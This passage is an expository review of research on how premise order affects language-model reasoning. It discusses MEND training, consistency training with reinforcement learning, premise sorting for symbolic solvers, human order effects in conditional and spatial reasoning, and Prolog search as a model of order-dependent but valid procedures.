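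The researchers compared several kinds of training. They trained one model on problems only in forward order, and another on the same problems with their solution steps in different valid orders. For example, a solver working out (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) can add or subtract first, but must multiply last. They trained a third model on shuffled problems with some distracting premises added, a method that Yao and colleagues call MEND.

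| Training | Forward | Random | Backward | Direction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward order only | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% | 39.8 points |
| Solution steps in varied orders | 79.6% | 44.1% | 32.9% | 46.7 points |
| Shuffled problems (MEND) | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 0.0 points |

These averages include one-step problems, which were easy for every model. On three-step problems, the model trained only on forward order scored 79.5% forward and 5.5% backward. With MEND, the scores were 88.5% forward and 86.0% backward. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the gap depended on the training and not only on one-way attention.

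Varying the order of the solution steps in training did not help with reordered premises. It raised accuracy on three-step problems from 79.5% to 87.0% when the premises were in forward order, but lowered it from 5.5% to 0.5% when they were in backward order. The premises in every training problem were still in forward order.

MEND was less successful with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The direction gap fell from 47.2 points to 1.7, but accuracy on four-step problems in forward order also fell, from 23.0% to 11.5%. The gap between orders can therefore shrink partly because accuracy falls in the easiest one.

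The forward-only models were trained on unusually uniform problems, which probably widened their gaps. But Yao and colleagues found that three existing maths models, including DeepSeekMath 7B, did best in forward order without this training. For DeepSeekMath, the drop in other orders grew as the problems got deeper. MEND's test problems used the same templates as its training problems, so the results don't show whether the benefit carries over to ordinary word problems.

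Another method, which needs no extra training, rewrites the question several times, solves each version, and takes the most common answer. With eight rewrites, the forward-only 3B model's score in backward order rose from 37.8% to 62.6%. But its score in forward order fell from 77.6% to 64.6%, because rewriting disturbed an order that had been helping it.

Tao cites a related method, order-centric augmentation, which also improves reasoning by training on logically equivalent orderings. The premises can go in any order, but each solution step must come after the steps it depends on. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that shuffling the premises matters most for the direction gap.

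Jiang and Zhai tried to train Qwen3.5-9B to give the same answer however a problem was written. They trained it on other relations and tested it on "in front of" and "behind". Fine-tuning on solved examples gave perfect scores on the training relations but hardly any improvement on the test. Reinforcement learning worked better, raising accuracy from 55.6% to 81.2% on the original versions and from 53.3% to 75.1% on the altered ones.

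However, altering the problem lowered the model's consistency more after reinforcement learning than before, relative to a rerun. Before training, the model gave the same answer 64.8% of the time when it saw the same prompt twice and 57.3% of the time when it saw the two versions, a difference of 7.5 points. Afterwards, the figures were 93.7% and 73.3%, a difference of 20.4 points. The model had become much less random, but many of its answers still depended on how the problem was written.

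The reward included a bonus for giving the same answer to different versions of a problem, but the bonus had no effect. The training method samples four answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Within the group, every "yes" gets one reward and every "no" gets another. The method then rescales the rewards, so only the number of right answers matters, not the size of the bonus. Jiang and Zhai changed the grouping so that the bonus could have an effect, but the bonus still made little consistent difference. When the answers to a problem varied, the most common one was usually right, so rewarding agreement had much the same effect as rewarding correctness.

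An earlier flaw in the same test shows how a fixed order can teach a model a shortcut. Each prompt begins with a list of everyone's names, and at first the program listed them in the order of the line. A solver could use the list alone to check which of the two people came first. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on these problems scored at least 99% at every length, but its average fell to 62.3% on the original versions when the researchers shuffled the names. The larger Qwen3.5-27B used the clue without any training on the task, scoring 90.5% with the names in order and 77.3% with them shuffled.

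### Sorting the premises first

Another approach changes the text instead of the model. *Premises Reordering in Forward Chaining Improves LLM Symbolic Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a method that first puts the premises in the order forward search would use them. A language model then translates the premises and the question into symbolic notation, and a logic solver, an ordinary program, works out the answer. On three sets of problems, the method did better than prompting-based methods and other solver-based methods.

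The sorting program can put the premises in exactly the order of the proof only if it has already found the proof, in which case the solver is unnecessary. If the conclusion can't be proved, no such order exists.

A looser ordering avoids this difficulty by putting each premise after any others that supply its conditions. For "if B then C", "if A then B" and A, this gives A, "if A then B", "if B then C". The program can sort the premises without the question, and it can leave distracting rules in the list. The only rules it can't sort are those that form a loop, such as "if A then B" and "if B then A".

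But the program still has to match the B in one premise to the B in another. This is trivial with letters. In ordinary language, the program may have to work out that "Anne is kind" satisfies a rule about "kind people". This matching is part of translating the premises into symbols, so a model that translates badly may also sort badly. When Zhou and colleagues had three open models sort the facts themselves, accuracy did not consistently improve. A sorting mistake is less serious than a translation mistake, though, because the conclusion still follows from the premises in the wrong order, provided none is lost or altered.

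The ICLR paper attributes its method's advantage to better translation and an easier search for the solver. But an easier search could improve accuracy only if the solver would otherwise run out of time or get stuck in a loop. To separate the two benefits, researchers could sort the premises for the translation and then shuffle the symbolic version before giving it to the solver. If accuracy stayed the same, the improvement would have come from the translation.

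## What an order effect can show about reasoning

The usual argument from premise order to pattern-matching is short:

1. Whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises does not depend on their order.
2. A model's accuracy does depend on their order.
3. So the model is not making valid inferences.

The argument fails as it stands because what follows from the premises doesn't determine how a solver finds it. For example, someone who goes through a list of rules once, applies each one correctly and then stops makes only valid inferences, but will finish far more proofs when the rules are in forward order.

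A stronger version adds the missing claims about the solver:

1. A solver that reliably applies the rules gives the right answer in every order, if it has enough time and memory.
2. The model has enough of both, because it solves the same problems in forward order.
3. In other orders it gives more wrong answers, and random variation can't explain the difference.
4. So the model does not reliably apply the rules.
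5. The best explanation is that it has learned patterns that fit the forward order.

GPT-4-turbo's lower score on reversed 12-rule proofs supports much of this. Chen and colleagues set the models to always pick the most probable token, which leaves little random variation.

The claim about time and memory is doubtful. A solver has more to look up and keep track of when the premises are in an awkward order, so success in forward order doesn't show that it has enough memory for backward order. A model that doesn't apply the rules reliably may still apply them much of the time, and learned patterns are only one possible explanation for its failures.

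How reliable a reasoner has to be is also open to dispute. Jiang and Zhai borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (knowledge of a language) and performance (its use on a particular occasion). A fluent speaker can still garble a sentence when tired. But under Jiang and Zhai's test, a single slip counts against competence, so people would fail it too.

They also draw on Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen's distinction between working out what a text describes and drawing conclusions from that interpretation. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. For example, the mistake about Thomas's lost bills could come from interpretation alone.

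### Order effects in people

If people can reason and their answers also depend on premise order, then an order effect can't rule out reasoning. Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997), in *The effect of premise order in conditional reasoning*, compared two inferences:

- **Modus ponens:** If the lamp is lit, the shop is open. The lamp is lit. So the shop is open.
- **Modus tollens:** If the lamp is lit, the shop is open. The shop is not open. So the lamp is not lit.

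Swapping the two premises made no difference to modus ponens, but it significantly increased the number of valid conclusions for modus tollens.

The researchers had predicted this from mental model theory, which holds that people reason by imagining the situations that the premises allow. People who read "if the lamp is lit, the shop is open" first imagine a lit lamp and an open shop. They don't think of a closed shop, which is the case they need for modus tollens. If the text starts with the closed shop, they have to imagine it from the beginning.

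The theory also implies that the effect should disappear if the rule itself makes people think of the closed shop, as "the lamp is lit only if the shop is open" does. The researchers found no order effect with rules of that form. Order also did not significantly affect how often people accepted common invalid arguments, such as "the shop is open, so the lamp is lit".

In *Ordering of Information in Conditional Reasoning*, Evans and colleagues (1998) asked people to judge whether arguments were valid. People tend to accept an argument more readily if its conclusion is negative, but this bias was much weaker when the conclusion came before the premises or when the two premises swapped places.

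Problems with several linked premises are closer to the tests for language models. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* (Ragni, Brand and Riesterer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 30 people read three premises about objects in a row, such as "A is left of B". Each premise disappeared when the next appeared. The participants then judged whether a fourth statement was consistent with the premises.

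| Pairs of objects, in the order of the text | Median error rate | Kendall tau |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 17% | 1 |
| B–C, C–D, A–B | 25% | −1/3 |
| C–D, A–B, B–C | 33% | −1/3 |

In an earlier experiment by Knauff and colleagues, the mean error rates for the same three orders were 39.7%, 40.1% and 50%.

The last two orders have the same tau but different error rates, so distance from forward order can't be the only factor. In the hardest order, the first two premises share no object, so the reader has to remember two separate pairs until the third premise connects them. A complete reversal (C–D, B–C, A–B) has a tau of −1, but each premise still shares an object with the one before. This suggests another reason GPT-4-turbo did better on reversed rules than on partly shuffled ones. Related rules stay closer together in a reversed list, which could help a solver whether it searches forward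 or backward.

Two other studies found that order matters when premises leave several possibilities open. In Mackiewicz's *Reasoning from promises presented in different orders*, people were slower and less accurate when the order of three premises required them to consider several situations instead of updating one. In Van der Henst's *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined* (1999), a premise that left the arrangement of objects uncertain caused less difficulty at the end than at the beginning.

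Some studies have found no order effect. *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* cites experiments in which discontinuous premises were no harder than continuous ones. However, its example changes "Joe is to the left of Rick" to "Rick is to the right of Joe" and leaves the premise in the same place, so it illustrates a change in wording, not order.

### Are the effects in models different?

One objection to this comparison is that the models' order effect was larger than people's and arose on an easier inference. Chen and colleagues' logic test uses only modus ponens. Order made no difference to people on that inference in Girotto and colleagues' experiment, but reversing the rules lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by 30.5 points. The two experiments that Chen and colleagues cite on human preferences are Girotto and colleagues' and one by Dekeyser and colleagues (2000).

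The people had to draw only one step from two premises, whereas PaLM 2-L had to use 12 rules. On proofs of four rules, GPT-4-turbo did about equally well whether the rules were in forward or backward order. In Ragni and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the median error rate nearly doubled with only three premises. Chen and colleagues did not test people on their problems, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether people or models would cope better with a reversed list of 12 rules.

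Ragni and colleagues' participants couldn't look back at earlier premises, but a language model has the whole text available. This makes the models' order effect harder to attribute to forgetting, although most models can't revise how they represented an early premise after reading a later one.

Even if order effects in models closely matched those in people, this would not show that models make valid inferences. Mental model theory explains the human effects by supposing that people imagine situations instead of applying formal rules, so a match might mean that neither people nor models apply such rules. But the human experiments show that an order effect is compatible with reasoning in the ordinary sense. Psychologists assume that people reason and use these effects to study how they do it.

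### Fallacies that disappear when the premises are reversed

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* compares models' mistakes with those predicted by a theory of human reasoning. One of its examples has two premises:

- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In an earlier study, 60% of people concluded that Mary has an ace. This doesn't follow, because the second possibility could be true and Sally could still have a king. According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king seems to support the answer about Mary, so they discard the other too early. If they learn about the king first, they have no alternatives to discard yet.

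The researchers used the theory to generate 383 problems designed to produce such fallacies, and tested 38 models on them. Reversing the order of the premises turned between 20% and 88% of the fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model. The reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 models. The researchers do not claim that people and models make these mistakes by the same process.

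The significance test may exaggerate the benefit of reversal. Its published results match a comparison of the original number of fallacies with that number minus the fallacies that reversal removed. For GPT-4.5, for example, 25 original fallacies and 17 removed would give the reported 68% reduction and test statistic of 3.03. Such a comparison leaves out any new fallacies that appeared after the reversal. If answers vary between runs, some old fallacies will disappear and some new ones will appear even when the order stays the same. Rerunning the original prompts, as Jiang and Zhai did in their tests, would show how many disappear by chance.

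### A correct procedure that depends on order

A simple backward search can loop forever without making an invalid inference, and this happens in Prolog too. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent, followed by two rules:

- `ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).`
- `ancestor(X, Y) :- ancestor(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and". According to the first rule, parents are ancestors. According to the second, X is an ancestor of Y if X is an ancestor of one of Y's parents.

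Prolog tries rules from top to bottom. To determine whether Ann is an ancestor of Cal, it first checks whether Ann is Cal's parent. That check fails, so it uses the second rule and looks for someone who has Ann as an ancestor and is Cal's parent. It finds Bob and returns yes.

With the two rules swapped, Prolog first searches for someone who has Ann as an ancestor. That search uses the same rule, which starts another such search, and so on. Prolog runs out of memory without answering, even though the rules are the same and every step is valid.

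The original order has a similar problem with false statements. If the question is whether Cal is an ancestor of Ann, the search fails to find a parent and then keeps applying the second rule forever. A test with only true statements would miss this fault.

Order can also make a search very slow. Suppose each of 20 statements, S1 to S20, has two rules. S1 has "S1 if S2 and X" and "S1 if S2 and Y", S2 has "S2 if S3 and X" and "S2 if S3 and Y", and so on. Y and S21 are facts, but X can't be proved. If the rule with X always comes first, then to prove S1, Prolog proves S2, fails to prove X, and has to prove S2 again for the other rule. The work doubles at each level, so Prolog looks up S21 1,048,576 (2²⁰) times. If the rule with Y always comes first, it looks up S21 once.

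In both examples, a bad order costs time or prevents an answer, but never leads Prolog to assert something false. If someone stopped the search early and counted "no proof found" as "no", the mistakes would all be true statements wrongly rejected. This gives a way to check whether a language model's mistakes resemble those of a correct search that ran out of time. The table shows how errors changed in Chen and colleagues' 12-rule problems, in percentage points compared with forward order:

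| Model | New order | Valid proofs | Wrongly denied that a proof exists | Invented a fact or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Tau of 0.5 | −20.5 | +10.0 | +10.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Backward | −12.5 | −0.5 | +13.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | Tau of 0.5 | −13.5 | +1.0 | +12.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | Backward | −30.5 | +0.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Tau of 0.5 | −29.0 | +30.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Backward | −28.5 | +10.0 | +16.5 |
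| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Tau of 0.5 | −16.5 | +31.0 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Backward | −16.0 | −0.5 | +16.5 |

Partial shuffling made GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini wrongly deny far more often that a proof existed, which is the error an unfinished search would produce. Full reversal mainly increased the number of invented statements in all four models. A correct search that runs out of time can't explain these, but a poor memory might, if the solver confuses statements it has proved with statements it still needs to prove. A memory that only loses information would lead to more wrong denials instead.

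### What the explanations predict

Reasoning can involve pattern-matching. Prolog matches patterns when it compares a goal with the conclusions of its rules, and modus ponens is a pattern too. The important distinction is between a model that has learned to recognize single valid steps, which it can combine in new ways, and one that has learned to recognize whole problems along with their solutions.

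The table compares three explanations of an order effect. The model may recall a familiar kind of solution, use a sound procedure with limited working memory, or do some of each.

| Test | Recalled pattern | Sound procedure, limited memory | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer problems | Accuracy falls beyond familiar lengths; even short problems may have a gap | Little or no gap on short problems; it grows with length until both orders fail | Gap usually grows, but some short problems have one |
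| Invented words | Accuracy falls if the pattern includes familiar words | Little change | Some fall in accuracy |
| Types of error | Unsupported steps; answers that fit a familiar problem | Unfinished proofs; false claims that no proof exists | Both |
| More reasoning | Little change | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks but may not disappear |
| Remembered problem with a new answer | Often gives the old answer | Gives the new answer or an unrelated wrong one | Sometimes gives the old answer |

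The best way to separate the explanations is to change the numbers in problems the model remembers. Researchers could put the original and changed versions in both forward and backward order, and count how often the model gives the old answer to the changed version. If this happened mainly in backward order, the model would seem to fall back on the remembered answer when the procedure became difficult. A model that only had limited working memory would have no particular reason to give the old answer. Researchers can't test this with Scheherazade, because the correct branch of each link restores the original premise.

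An order effect on very short problems, such as the one Code Llama 13B shows on one two-premise argument, is also informative because two premises should not overload a solver's memory. But something other than recall could still cause the effect. People do better on modus tollens when its two premises are reversed, which mental model theory attributes to how they represent the if-then premise.

Changing only the length of the problems does little to distinguish between the explanations. On the line-of-people problems, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly in 97.0% of pairs with four people, but in only 56.8% of pairs with 1,024. It got exactly one version right in 32.7% of the longer pairs. Limited memory could cause this decline, but so could patterns learned mostly from short lists. The two versions also differed in wording.

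Invented words rule out only some kinds of recall, since Chen and colleagues' models could still have learned the general form of such proofs. In Jiang and Zhai's tests, Qwen3.5-27B had an accuracy of 87.1% with invented comparative terms, but with invented words for directions, accuracy on the altered version was only 54.6%. No tested model's answers to the direction problems agreed much more often than would be expected from its tendency to say "yes". The prompt had explained how the direction words related to each other, so a solver that relied only on the stated rules should have managed both kinds of problem.

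If limited memory causes the gap, extra reasoning should narrow it by giving the solver somewhere to store intermediate results. GPT-5.4 became much more consistent on lines of up to 1,024 people when it reasoned before answering. But a model that had learned patterns for single steps would benefit in the same way. A smaller gap is therefore evidence against recall of whole solutions, but we can infer little from it about how the model carries out each step.

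A mixture of procedure and recall is hard to test because it can fit almost any pair of scores. On the 12-rule problems, PaLM 2-L scored 88.0% in forward order and 57.5% in backward order. It could have had a procedure that solved 57.5% of the problems in any order, and recalled patterns that solved 72% in forward order only. If the two were independent, the forward score would be 0.575 + 0.425 × 0.72, or about 88%. But a model that recalled nothing would get the same two scores, to within half a point, if it applied each of the 12 rules correctly 98.9% of the time in forward order and 95.5% in backward order.

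### Why equal scores do not prove reasoning

A model that performs equally well whatever the order of the premises is not necessarily reasoning. *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2025) tested two Llama models and two OpenAI reasoning models on 13,640 problems about invented words. Most of the problems had their premises in a natural sequence, such as A–B, B–C, C–D. The researchers then repeated the test with the premises in random order.

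Accuracy stayed about the same overall, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' ability was fairly general. Llama 3.3 70B gained about 8 points on problems about sameness and difference. But the larger OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost around 5 points on six of the eight types of problem. On problems that gave an invented word a meaning, its error rate rose almost tenfold, from 0.8% to 7.5%, though it was still highly accurate.

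Even identical scores would leave room for a shortcut. Some of the problems use only "same" and "opposite", as in this illustration:

- Bex is the opposite of Tol.
- Tol is the same as Rud.
- Rud is the opposite of Fim.
- Is Bex the same as Fim?

A solver can ignore the names and count how many times "opposite" appears in the premises. An even count means "same" and an odd count means "opposite". Here the count is two, so the answer is yes. The count is the same in all six orders of the premises, so shuffling them cannot expose this shortcut.

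An irrelevant premise can make the shortcut of counting "opposite" statements fail. If the problem adds "Fim is the opposite of Gan", the count becomes three and the shortcut gives the wrong answer, although the relation between Bex and Fim has not changed. Raemaekers and colleagues included irrelevant premises in some problems. On the same-and-opposite problems, these premises made the two Llama models significantly less accurate but had little effect on the OpenAI models. The Llama models may have relied on a shortcut like this, or they may have had trouble deciding which premises mattered.
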